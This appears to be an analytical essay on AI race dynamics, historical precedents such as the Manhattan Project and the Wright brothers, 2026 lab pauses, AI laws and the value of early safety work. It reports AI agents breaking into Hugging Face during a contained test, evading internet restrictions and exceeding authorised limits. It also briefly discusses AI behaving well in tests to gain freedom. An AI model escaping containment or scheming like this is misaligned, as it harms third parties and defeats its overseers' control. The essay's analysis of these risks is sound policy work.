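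The danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Teams then can't tell whether cutting corners would make any difference, whereas a team that knows a rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut them, because a slight loss of safety could decide the race. Once teams know their own capabilities, learning their rivals' can raise or lower the danger. It lowers the danger when enmity and μ are both low.

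This is a problem for anyone who wants more warning time, because the published test scores and financial reports that help regulators judge how close AGI may be also show each company how close its rivals are. But secrecy makes it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements, as Armstrong and colleagues note.

The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. In the model, every precaution slows a team down, whereas real customers may pay more for an AI that reliably does what they ask. The model also has only one possible disaster, at the very end, so teams can't learn from smaller accidents first.

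### The safety record of the bomb project

The Manhattan Project took one catastrophic risk seriously. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and that the reaction might spread throughout the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton, while Hans Bethe and others checked the physics. They found that very hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it, so the reaction would die out.

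*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports that Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere, and that the atomic test went ahead because the calculated risk was lower. The paper places this discussion after the defeat of Germany, but it began three years earlier. Bethe later insisted that there had never been any real chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

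The ignition check needed only a few theorists, who had well-understood physics to work with and could do it without delaying anyone else. Nobody has a comparable theory for predicting whether an AI system will stay under control, so an AI project would have to slow down and run experiments to get even a rough answer. Expert calculations can also be wrong. In 1954, scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the first bombs, expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. The yield was 15 megatons because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the bomb's ingredients.

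The project was much less careful with smaller dangers. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian was working alone at night at Los Alamos when he dropped a metal brick onto a plutonium core. The brick reflected neutrons back into the core, which briefly started a chain reaction, and the radiation killed him 25 days later. Nine months after the accident, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues an experiment with the same core, using a screwdriver to hold part of the apparatus in place. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. Los Alamos stopped doing such experiments by hand only after this second accident.

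A well-funded project can evidently keep the habits of a race after the race is over. Japan had announced its surrender before either accident, so the men weren't racing anyone. The laboratory had ample money and some of the best physicists in the world, and Daghlian's death had already shown the danger by the time of Slotin's demonstration.

The race against Germany was largely a mistake. *Are you really in a race?* gives three reasons for the German decision of June 1942 not to attempt a full-scale programme. The physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. And Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, couldn't promise that a chain reaction would not ignite the atmosphere. Fear of igniting the atmosphere, which led to a quick calculation in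 America, may therefore have helped to stop the German programme.

The Americans didn't learn how little progress the Germans had made toward a bomb until November 1944, when an intelligence mission found some of the German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, then left Los Alamos, but nearly everyone else stayed. They tested the bomb ten weeks after Germany surrendered. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that the scientists' fear of Hitler may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade. That is speculative, because even without that fear the United States might have built them quickly for use against Japan or to keep ahead of the Soviet Union.

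The same essay describes a second mistake, the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles by about 1960. A 1961 estimate put the number at four, when the United States had about forty. By then, fear of the gap had led the United States to speed up its own missile programme.

The race model shows how overestimating a rival reduces safety. With full enmity, a leader at 0.8 that believes its rival is at 0.7, when the rival is really at 0.5, will set *s* at 0.1 instead of 0.3. Better information would make this leader three times as safe. This doesn't contradict what Armstrong and colleagues found about information, because the teams in their model may be ignorant but never systematically overestimate each other. Real governments do, so *Are you really in a race?* advises checking that a race exists before joining it.

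### What the laboratories did after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, during a cybersecurity test that was meant to be contained. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites two reasons for tighter safeguards. One is this incident, and the other is early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", a danger threshold in the company's rules for cyber capabilities.

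Axios reported that OpenAI had by then paused part of its training for two weeks. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing Astra on 3 September.

According to Constantin, Anthropic at first saw no need to pause. But in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

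OpenAI went further in September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. It said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with tests and any other work in which they used tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

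These decisions show that a large company can delay even with strong rivals close behind. They are better evidence than any promise, because OpenAI gave up training time and a product it could have sold. They also show the limits of voluntary delay. OpenAI stopped only after its agents had caused trouble, and its first pause lasted two weeks, far less time than a two-year safety research project would need.

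The incidents gave the companies a chance to learn from a failure before AGI, which the race model leaves out. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes extensive changes that OpenAI had made by November. The company had rebuilt its research systems so that it could train frontier models without live internet access. It monitored models in most settings, including all internal uses that involved tools, and required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and then to release. Developers also had to provide stronger evidence of good behaviour during training. OpenAI says that these requirements slow its releases.

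The delay from the new precautions seems manageable. If a company's computing power doubles every year, it grows by a fifth in about three months, so monitoring that adds 20% to the computing power needed for everything it runs would set the company back by roughly that long. A company with a year's lead would still be well ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind unless its rivals took on similar monitoring.

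Governments can also force a delay. Hashim reports that in June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6, and that officials approved early customers one by one. Concerns about cyberattacks had blocked Anthropic's Fable model earlier that month. Hashim calls this a licensing system in practice, though officials had not set a clear standard for when a model was safe to release. These controls cover only release, so a company could still use a dangerous model internally.

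Outside inspectors are a newer source of pressure. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators may see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems where their work requires it, and may talk to the engineers responsible. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.

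This access is real but limited. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo is sending six people for four months, or two person-years. OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave confidential information out of its reports, but not to omit findings merely because they are unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but doesn't think evaluators have the same access as employees, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised them.

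California sued OpenAI in November. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, alleges that the company lost control of its AI in about 80 incidents and that its culture puts growth before safety. No court has ruled on these claims. Even so, a lawsuit can make carelessness more expensive for a company that has a lot of money and is easy to find.

### One central project or several

If competition makes large projects careless, merging them might help. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, describes seven features that a merged project would need. It doesn't say whether the United States should create one.

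- Fast, protected channels through which technical staff can report dangers to the leadership
- Rules for pausing work in an emergency
- A board of technical experts with binding authority
- Separate teams to audit the project and estimate its risks
- A division that follows foreign projects and plans for diplomatic crises
- Research on how to verify an international agreement
- Limits on how much of the research AI systems may take over

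The pause rules are the most detailed. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run, much as a worker at Toyota can stop the production line. Keeping it stopped would require approval from increasingly senior people, with the board making the final decision. Before training resumed, the team would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Moving past major checkpoints, such as the model's first internal use, would require more than a simple majority of the board.

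Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for a system much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause at some point. A single project could then apply one threshold to all its work, without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it. She points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to relax its safeguards in that situation.

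Private companies can adopt some of these features without merging. OpenAI, for example, now uses safety cases. But a company can rewrite its own rules when they become inconvenient, whereas under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, Congress would give the board's decisions legal force.

A centralized American project would still have foreign rivals, and they would probably be more hostile than rival companies are. The race model gives a rough idea of the effect if governments merge five companies with an enmity of 0.5 into two national projects with an enmity of 1. If everyone knows everyone's capability and μ is 1, the chance of disaster is about 67% both before and after the merger. If the two governments could keep their enmity at 0.5, the chance after the merger would be about 42%. On these assumptions, most of the benefit of having fewer projects disappears if a merger also makes the remaining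 rivals more afraid of each other.

Concentration of power matters as well as safety from accidents. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds it very unclear whether merging Western projects would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad because of this concern. Whoever controlled the only Western AGI would have no domestic competitor to expose or resist abuses. Forethought recommends improving whichever arrangement comes about instead of trying to make a central project more likely. That seems sensible, since most of Hastings-Woodhouse's proposals would also help if several companies adopted them.

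Hendrycks and colleagues raise a different objection. They argue that a state that saw a rival trying to dominate the world with AI would sabotage the attempt, because it would be in danger whether the rival kept control of its AI or lost it. The state could start by spying, and later might tamper with training, launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and in the worst case fire missiles. A government could bury its data centres to protect them, but Hendrycks and colleagues think construction would then take three to five times as long and would still leave them exposed to insiders and hackers.

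"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate AI. It compares the resulting standoff to nuclear deterrence and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If deterrence worked, it could delay superintelligence and give everyone more time for safety work. States could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would reveal whether a rival was taking precautions. But a project that expected an attack might hide its work and hurry to finish, and outside safety researchers would then have less access than they do now.

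Deterrence also depends on each side judging correctly what the other is doing. The Americans took more than two years to discover that Germany had decided against a full-scale bomb programme. With AI, a similar mistake could lead a state to attack a data centre that was only running chatbots.

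## What can protect against a breakthrough that comes without warning

Spies and inspectors can look for a rival's data centres, but nobody would know to look for a small team with a new paradigm and perhaps ten rented chips. Such a team would also do very little safety work of its own. Byrnes's upper estimate for the research is 30 person-years. If the team gave a tenth of that to safety, that would be three person-years, hardly more than Apollo Research is putting into its visit to OpenAI. Most of the protection would have to come from laws that bind the team, or from existing safety work by others that the team chooses to use.

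### The legal thresholds

Laws on advanced AI mostly use the number of arithmetic operations in a training run to determine whom they regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) explains. The three states also reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

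| Law | When it applies | Operations in training | Revenue test for the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2025 | 10²⁵ | None |
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 10²⁶ | $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 10²⁶ | $500 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | A few duties from January 2027, most from January 2028 | 10²⁶ | $500 million |

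The state laws are fairly demanding for the companies they cover. Large developers have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. New York can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also be the first American state to require a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026).

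Suppose a start-up of 12 people rents 20 H100 chips for 60 days at $2.30 per chip per hour and runs them at 40% of their top speed. It would pay about $66,000 and perform about 4 × 10²² operations, twice as many as Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI would need. That is about 1/240 of the European threshold and 1/2,400 of the American one. The start-up also has hardly any revenue, so it falls below every threshold in the table.

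European law does cover some models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can decide that a smaller model poses a systemic risk, and developers of ordinary general-purpose models have lighter duties. But the Commission's guidelines set a rough lower limit of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models, which is still more than the start-up used. Most of the duties also begin only when a developer puts a model on the market.

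The American laws could miss a new paradigm even if it needed a lot of computing power. California's law covers only "foundation models", which developers train on a broad data set, and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the same definition for New York. A system that learned from scratch by acting in a virtual world might have no broad data set. Developers must publish a report on a model by the time they release it, but Byrnes expects a small team to reach superintelligence before releasing anything. New York also exempts some academic research, so the law might not apply to a university group there at all.

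California's legislators knew about part of this gap. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) includes a finding that smaller companies' models may pose a catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need another law. For now, the law encourages developers to report serious incidents with smaller models but does not require it. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from 2027. However, it must keep them aimed at the most advanced models and at "well-resourced" developers, so the review will probably raise the thresholds as the big companies' models advance.

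Lowering the threshold to 10²² operations would catch the start-up, but also anyone who spent about $16,000 renting chips. Officials would then have to pick out one dangerous project from many harmless ones.

### Whether the team uses existing safety work

A team that no law reaches can still use safety work that others have published. For this to happen, the team has to realise what it has built, know that the safety work exists, find that it applies to its design, and accept the cost of using it. Suppose the chances of these are 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6, each assuming that the earlier steps have gone well. The chance of adoption is then

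0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6 ≈ 0.06

or about 6%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how quickly a few middling chances multiply into a small one.

| Step | Chance | Chance of adoption if this step were certain | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team realises what it has | 0.5 | 12.6% | Tests that work across paradigms, contact with outside researchers |
| It knows of the safety work | 0.7 | 9.0% | Published methods, contact with outside researchers |
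| The work applies to its design | 0.3 | 21.0% | Methods and tests that work across paradigms |
| It accepts the cost | 0.6 | 10.5% | Safe defaults in common tools, norms on disclosure |

A team could easily misjudge its own breakthrough. Byrnes expects the decisive algorithms to look obscure until very shortly before superintelligence, much as probabilistic programming does today. That method wins on a few benchmarks and has some enthusiastic supporters, but most AI researchers ignore it. Tests that work on any kind of system would give the team a better idea of what its system could do. The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles are a modest example, since both LLMs and Jolicoeur-Martineau's tiny network could attempt them. One round of tests would not be enough, because a brain-like AI would go on learning and might, within a week, work out something it had failed to understand when tested.

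Publishing more papers would help only a little, because many of these researchers have probably heard of AI safety already. Byrnes says almost everyone he can think of doing the most dangerous kind of research describes it in words that suggest safety, such as "controllability" or "robustness". He thinks they are sincere but mistaken. A researcher who believes his new algorithm *is* safety work is unlikely to look for other safety work, so a colleague who argues with him may do more good than another paper.

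The third step is the weakest because most alignment research now concerns LLMs. When Byrnes opened the Alignment Forum, a website for technical alignment research, he had to scroll past 20 posts to find one that didn't depend on LLMs. Some of that work would be useless for a different design. For example, a monitor that reads an LLM's written reasoning wouldn't work on a system that doesn't reason in words. A sandbox, a sealed environment for testing software, depends much less on how the system inside it works.

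A small team would probably find it harder to make time for safety work than to pay for it. If monitoring added a fifth to its computing needs, as at OpenAI, the start-up would need four more chips, at about $220 a day. But someone would have to set up the monitoring and read the results, and a team of 12 has few people to spare. A team that knows of no close rival has less reason to hurry, though it may still do so if its money is running out.

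Safe defaults would help even a team that had never thought about AGI. Suppose the most popular software for training AI blocked internet access, recorded what the system did and stopped each run after a fixed time by default. If 80% of teams kept these settings, and the settings suited the design 30% of the time, they would protect 24% of teams, four times as many as in the first calculation. The protection would be basic, however. The Hugging Face break-in showed that containment can fail, and researchers tend to switch off settings that get in their way.

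Disclosure norms could give other people time to help. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and waits, often for 90 days, before publishing. An AI researcher with an alarming result has no such obvious person to tell. Physicists faced this problem in early 1939, when Szilard asked colleagues to keep their work on chain reactions secret and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway. Byrnes sees danger either way, because everyone will move faster if the AI method gets out, and few outsiders can study the risks if it stays secret.

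A small, trusted group that could receive such reports in confidence would reduce both dangers. California already has an office that takes reports of critical safety incidents, even from members of the public, but the legal definition covers only incidents involving the largest models. Extending that definition to any AI system would cost little.

Officials or safety researchers could also get to know the people who work on unusual approaches. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. If one official could keep up with 200 of them, 350 officials could cover them all. A large government could afford that, but the decisive idea might come from someone who attends no conferences.

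Even a much better chance of adoption might not be enough if the method spread. If ten teams could build the system and each independently had a 90% chance of adopting the safety work, the chance that all ten would adopt it would be only 35%.

### What Byrnes would prepare now

Byrnes wants researchers to work on alignment, sandbox tests and a general plan for AGI while the next paradigm still looks irrelevant, preferably before it produces even a toy demonstration. It is hard to prepare for a design that nobody has invented, but he answers that if the next paradigm resembles the brain, researchers can study the brain now, as he does. If he is right about the paradigm, this would considerably improve the third step of adoption. One reader of his essay objected that there may be many new paradigms, some safer than others, and work based on the brain would help less with those.

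He does not expect brain-like AI to do the safety work for us. He thinks that by the time such systems were good enough at alignment research to be useful, they would find it much easier to invent superintelligence, which would need only a little more tinkering. Alignment would still require them to foresee problems that nobody had met before, and people would have trouble telling whether an AI's proposed solution was right or merely impressive. He is happy for researchers to use LLMs as ordinary tools. LLMs have since improved more than he expected, so they may be able to do more early safety work than he allowed for.

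Byrnes has little hope for regulation. He thinks governments are so unlikely to control people who try out toy models and post the results online that discussing it is a waste of time. He sees some small benefit in governments announcing that AI companies may cooperate on safety without breaking competition law, and thinks liability rules might help a little. He also supports teaching people about risks from AI other than LLMs, partly because some of those people will go on to do safety research.

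Byrnes thinks campaigns against LLMs could even do harm, because researchers working on alternatives can agree that LLMs are bad and present their own work as the safe choice. His own warning carries a similar risk. Another reader asked whether people who believe that any small group could suddenly build AGI might decide to build it first. Byrnes rejects that conclusion and considers inventing the next paradigm part of the problem, but not everyone who accepts his forecast will agree.

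### A treaty that would limit research

Four researchers at MIRI have drafted a treaty that would try to restrict the kind of research Byrnes thinks governments cannot control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would stop progress towards superintelligence until it was safe to continue, possibly for decades. They acknowledge there is no political will for this today and suggest building up to it in stages.

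The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The start-up with 20 chips would therefore need both approval and monitoring. The team Byrnes imagines, with ten H100s, would need approval for its run of 2 × 10²² operations, but its chips would be unmonitored, so the coalition would have to rely on the team to ask for approval.

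Limits on chips would also weaken as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. To stay equally strict, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop below one chip within three years, and governments would have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Progress can come in jumps. The transformer alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. A different paradigm might need far less still, and Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would not be robust if such a paradigm succeeded.

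For these reasons the treaty would restrict research as well as computers. It would cover work in any paradigm that brought AI much closer to superintelligence or made general-purpose AI much cheaper to train. The commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* mentions brain-inspired AI and connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, as fields the limits might later cover. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

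Unlike current laws, these rules would apply to a small team no matter how few chips it had. Each country would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and receive reports of dangerous discoveries made by accident. Investigators could interview researchers and track where they worked, and whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad.

The draft's commentary concedes that this would be hard to enforce. Intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret project, but a new paradigm might need only a few people and ordinary hardware. The drafters count on most researchers wanting legal, paid work, which seems reasonable, and a ban would probably delay a breakthrough by a small team. But it would also drive the remaining researchers, many of whom now publish openly, into secrecy. They would tend to be the people who cared least about rules,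 so adoption might become even less likely.

The draft treats the American controls on encryption, which lasted until 1996, as a precedent for restricting research. Byrnes treats an American attempt to restrict an algorithm as a warning, because people spread it anyway and the restrictions failed in court. His argument is more convincing for small teams, since anyone can copy an algorithm in seconds, whereas enriching uranium requires a factory.

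Scher and colleagues list several other drawbacks. The world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and investors would lose money. Governments could also abuse their power to monitor researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. This reply is much stronger if superintelligence is near. If it is fifty years away, researchers would be monitored for decades before the danger became real.

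The limits could also block the safety work that a small-team breakthrough would require. A safety project on how the brain learns may also reveal how to build brain-like AI. Officials would have to decide which of these projects to allow, and a cautious official might refuse them all.

Governments could adopt some of the proposal without banning anything. Regular contact with researchers and a confidential way to report accidental discoveries would make adoption more likely, and neither would give people much reason to hide.

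### How the Wright brothers avoided killing themselves

A small team can be careful without anyone forcing it to be. In 1896 the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal, who had made many successful flights, lost control of his glider, fell and broke his neck. News of his death drew the Wright brothers to the problem of flight, and they planned their work to avoid dying the same way.

The Wrights worked on control before power as part of this plan. They often flew their gliders as kites from the ground, so that a crash would hurt nobody. When they went up themselves, they stayed low and landed on the soft sand at Kitty Hawk. They made hundreds of glides in 1902 before building a powered machine. Flying remained dangerous. In September 1908 Orville crashed during the trials at Fort Myer. He was badly hurt, and his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, died.

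People who take the Wrights as a model for AI disagree about how the brothers worked. On one account, they used trial and error. No theory was good enough to design an aeroplane from, so they could learn to control one only by building machines and flying them. If AGI is developed the same way, early safety work is unlikely to succeed, because a team would have to build AGI to learn how to control it.

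The other account is that the Wrights solved most of the problem before they had an aeroplane, because testing one they couldn't control might have killed them. They watched birds and learned what they could from their kites and wind tunnel, so they needed very few dangerous tests. This account fits the order of events better. The brothers made plenty of errors, but most led only to a broken kite or a bad reading in the tunnel.

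For AI, this suggests looking for the equivalent of a kite, which would be a small, weak version of the new design that a team can study safely before building a strong one. This might not work because a capable AI, unlike a kite, might behave well in tests in order to be given more freedom, then act differently once it had it. Some people doubt that AI systems will ever scheme like this. In the incidents of 2026, AI agents did harm that nobody had asked for, which is worrying but is weaker evidence of scheming than an AI deliberately hiding its intentions would be.

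The Wrights also had unusually good reasons to be careful. An aeroplane that its pilot couldn't control was no use to them, so the same work made flight both possible and safe. A small AI team will have a similar reason to work on alignment if an AI has to be aligned before it can do anything useful, but otherwise the team may leave the problem for later. The brothers risked mainly their own lives, while a careless AI team would endanger everyone else too.

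Above all, the Wright brothers knew from Lilienthal's death what could go wrong. The first people to work with X-rays had no such warning. They calibrated their equipment with their bare hands, and many later had them amputated. A small AI team might be just as ignorant of the danger if its system had seemed harmless before the breakthrough.

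## Why the small-team case gives early safety work more weight, and how much

A small AI team would need other people's earlier safety work because it would have little time or money to do its own. A large project would need it less. Similarly, the first people to use X-rays could easily have protected themselves if someone had already shown what X-rays do to skin. A rough calculation can show how much more early safety work is worth in the small-team case, though the answer changes a lot with the assumptions.

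### A calculation with invented numbers

The safety work available when AGI arrives is

total = early stock + safety share × yearly budget × warning time

The early stock is all the safety work people have done before AGI is in sight. Suppose it cost $1 billion (all the figures here are invented to keep the arithmetic simple). A large project that spends $100 billion a year, 1% of it on safety, and has three years' warning would add $3 billion. A small team that spends $5 million a year, 10% of it on safety, and has half a year's warning would add $250,000.

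| | Large project | Small team |
|---|---|---|
| Early stock | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Late safety work | $3 billion | $0.25 million |
| Total | $4 billion | $1.00025 billion |
| Early work as a share of the total | 25% | 99.98% |

How much the small team spends on safety hardly matters, because even its whole budget for a year would add only half a percent to the early stock. The difference between the two columns comes almost entirely from the large project's $3 billion, which depends on three uncertain numbers. If competition pushed the project's safety share down to 0.1%, its late work would come to $300 million, and early work would be 77% of the total. So people who expect large projects to neglect safety have less reason to single out the small-team case, because early work would matter almost as much in the large-project case.

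### What an extra dollar adds

How much good more early work would do depends on how the chance of success grows with the amount of work, so early work could make up a large share of the total and adding more could still do little good. Nobody knows how much work alignment will take, even to within a factor of ten.

The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* offers a simple way to reason about such problems. It assumes that a problem stays unsolved until the total work reaches some hidden threshold, and then is completely solved. If the threshold lies between x and y, and is as likely to fall between $1 billion and $10 billion as between $10 billion and $100 billion, then the chance that an amount z will be enough is

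log(z/x) / log(y/x)

If x is $100 million and y is $1 trillion, the small team's total of $1 billion has a 25% chance of being enough, and the large project's total of $4 billion has a 40% chance. Every doubling of the total adds the same 7.5 percentage points, so an extra dollar adds less when the total is already large. An extra $10 million of early work adds about 0.11 points to the small team's chance and 0.027 points to the large project's, so an extra early dollar is worth about 4 times as much in the small-team case.

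More generally, a dollar spent early is worth 1 + (late work / early stock) times as much with a small team as with a large project. If the early stock grew to $10 billion while the large project still added $3 billion of late work, the ratio would fall to 1.3. The argument for preparing for a small team weakens as the early stock grows.

Logarithmic returns are only a starting assumption, and the Global Priorities Project warns that they fail when a problem includes a predictable minimum of routine work. Suppose that making any AGI safe takes at least $2 billion of testing on the finished system. A small team with $1 billion of early work by others and $250,000 of its own work would then have no chance of making its AGI safe, even with a little more early work.

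*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) instead uses an S-shaped curve, on which small amounts of work achieve little, moderate amounts achieve a lot, and further work adds little. It models a single funder who decides each year how much to spend without knowing when AGI will come. Increasing the funder's starting money from $40 million to $400 million raises the modelled chance of success by about 5 percentage points. Going from $400 million to $4 billion adds about 22 points, and going from $4 billion to $40 billion adds 35. With logarithmic returns, all three increases would have added the same amount.

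An S-shaped curve can reverse the original result. For example, let the chance of success be x²/(x² + 100), where x is the total in billions of dollars, so that $10 billion gives an even chance. The small team then has a 1% chance and the large project about 14%. An extra early dollar is worth three times as much with the large project, because that project is nearing the steep part of the curve, while the small team will almost certainly fail.

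Cook and Corlouer's model includes a "fire alarm", a short period before AGI in which the funder knows the date and can spend much faster. A six-month alarm improves the outcome by 36% compared with no alarm, and a one-year alarm by 56%. They were somewhat surprised to find that it is best to spend more in the years before the alarm if there will be one. This counts somewhat against the claim that early work gains value when there is no warning. They don't explain the result, but it is probably due to the S-shaped curve, since early work is worth more if later work will bring the total amount of work up to the steep part of the curve.

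### How likely the small-team case has to be

Even if the factor of 4 is right, it has to be weighed against how likely each case is. Let *p* be the chance that a small team builds AGI, given that somebody does, and *a* the chance that the team adopts the existing safety work. If a large project is certain to adopt it, the small-team case provides more than half of an early dollar's expected value when

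4 × *a* × *p* > 1 − *p*

which means that *p* has to exceed 1/(1 + 4*a*).

| Chance that the small team adopts the work | Small-team case dominates if its probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 24% | 51% |
| 6% | 80% |

The 6% and 24% are the illustrative chances of adoption given earlier, without and with safe defaults in common software. Someone who agrees with Byrnes that the next paradigm will probably come from a small group could accept the middle rows and still put the small-team case first. But he estimates that nearly everyone else in the field expects LLMs to get there first, and most of them would presumably choose a *p* well below 20%.

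A large project might not use the work either. If there were a 70% chance that it would, the last threshold would drop from 80% to about 74%. The S-shaped curve above has a bigger effect. With that curve, the small-team case would need a probability of 75% even with full adoption.

At a 10% probability, the small-team case provides 31% of an early dollar's value if the team always adopts the safety work, 18% if it adopts the work half the time, and less than 3% if it adopts the work 6% of the time. Most of the disagreement about how much to prepare for a small team could therefore come from different views about adoption, even among people who agree on how likely such a team is to succeed.

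### Ord and Cotton-Barratt on early and late effort

The calculation so far treats a dollar of early work as equal to a dollar of late work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2014 that when work is done can easily change its value by a factor of ten in either direction.

Ord's main argument for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may learn that another kind matters more, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation would have helped more. Ord thinks specific research done decades ahead could quite plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

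He also described work that is more valuable when done early. Course setting, or checking whether a field is heading in the right direction, helps more if people do it before they have gone far the wrong way. Training benefits the rest of a career. Growth can add even more value, because new members of a movement can recruit others, and an early hour of recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. Finally, some research has to go through a long series of stages, each of which depends on the one before, though Ord was least sure how much this reason matters. He concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on course setting, training and growth, and do more of the specific research after that.

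His advice assumed there was plenty of time. The expert survey he used gave 2040 as the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI. Nearly half the time between his essay and that date has now passed, so growth has fewer years to compound. Growth also depends on somebody noticing when specific research should start. Money and trained people are useful because they can go wherever they turn out to be needed, but if a small team builds AGI without warning, nobody will know where to send them.

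To include Ord's argument in the same calculation, suppose that early research is worth a tenth as much as late research, and that a funder can either pay for research now or save the money until AGI is in sight. The early stock then counts as $100 million, and the large project's total falls to $3.1 billion. A saved dollar does ten times as much good as a dollar spent now if the project is large, but none if the team is small, because the funder learns of the project too late to spend it. Spending now is therefore better only if the probability of the small-team case is above 22.5% when the team is certain to adopt the work, 37% when it adopts the work half the time, and more than 80% when it does so 6% of the time. These thresholds are close to the ones in the table, though they apply to a different question. If early research were worth as much as late research, spending now would never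 be worse, apart from the interest that the saved money could earn.

Formal models give different answers about how fast a funder should spend. Cook and Corlouer recommend spending between 5% and 35% of the available money each year, while funders of AI safety were spending at most 3% in 2022. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a different model and finds that the best rate never exceeds 5%, even if AGI is expected soon. Neither model compares large projects with small teams, but the gap between their results shows how much the answer depends on the way returns and growth are modelled.

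Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, made a comparison that is closer to the one between the two models of AGI. He asked whether safety work should aim at AI that comes within 20 years or at AI that comes 20 to 70 years from now. Nearly everyone he knew thought the later period more likely. But far more people will have had time to work on the problem by then, and with logarithmic returns each of them will add less. His formula multiplies three ratios:

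value of "soon" work / value of "later" work = (ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of relevance) × (total resources later / total resources soon)

Relevance measures how well people today can tell what will be useful. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22 for the probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for resources, which makes an extra unit of work on AI that comes soon about 3.3 times as valuable. But the estimates varied widely: the five for resources alone ranged from 1.4 to 30, which would put the result anywhere from 0.46 to 9.9.

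He then assumed the opposite about growth, that work done today attracts more work, so a field that is 1% bigger now stays 1% bigger. In that case, the time left before AI arrives doesn't matter, only the probabilities and the amount of work done so far. Using the medians, he got 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which made work on later AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work on earlier AI. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models, and concluded that neither kind of work was likely to be several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other. In another essay, he extends the logarithmic reasoning from a single problem to a whole field of research, which probably describes alignment better.

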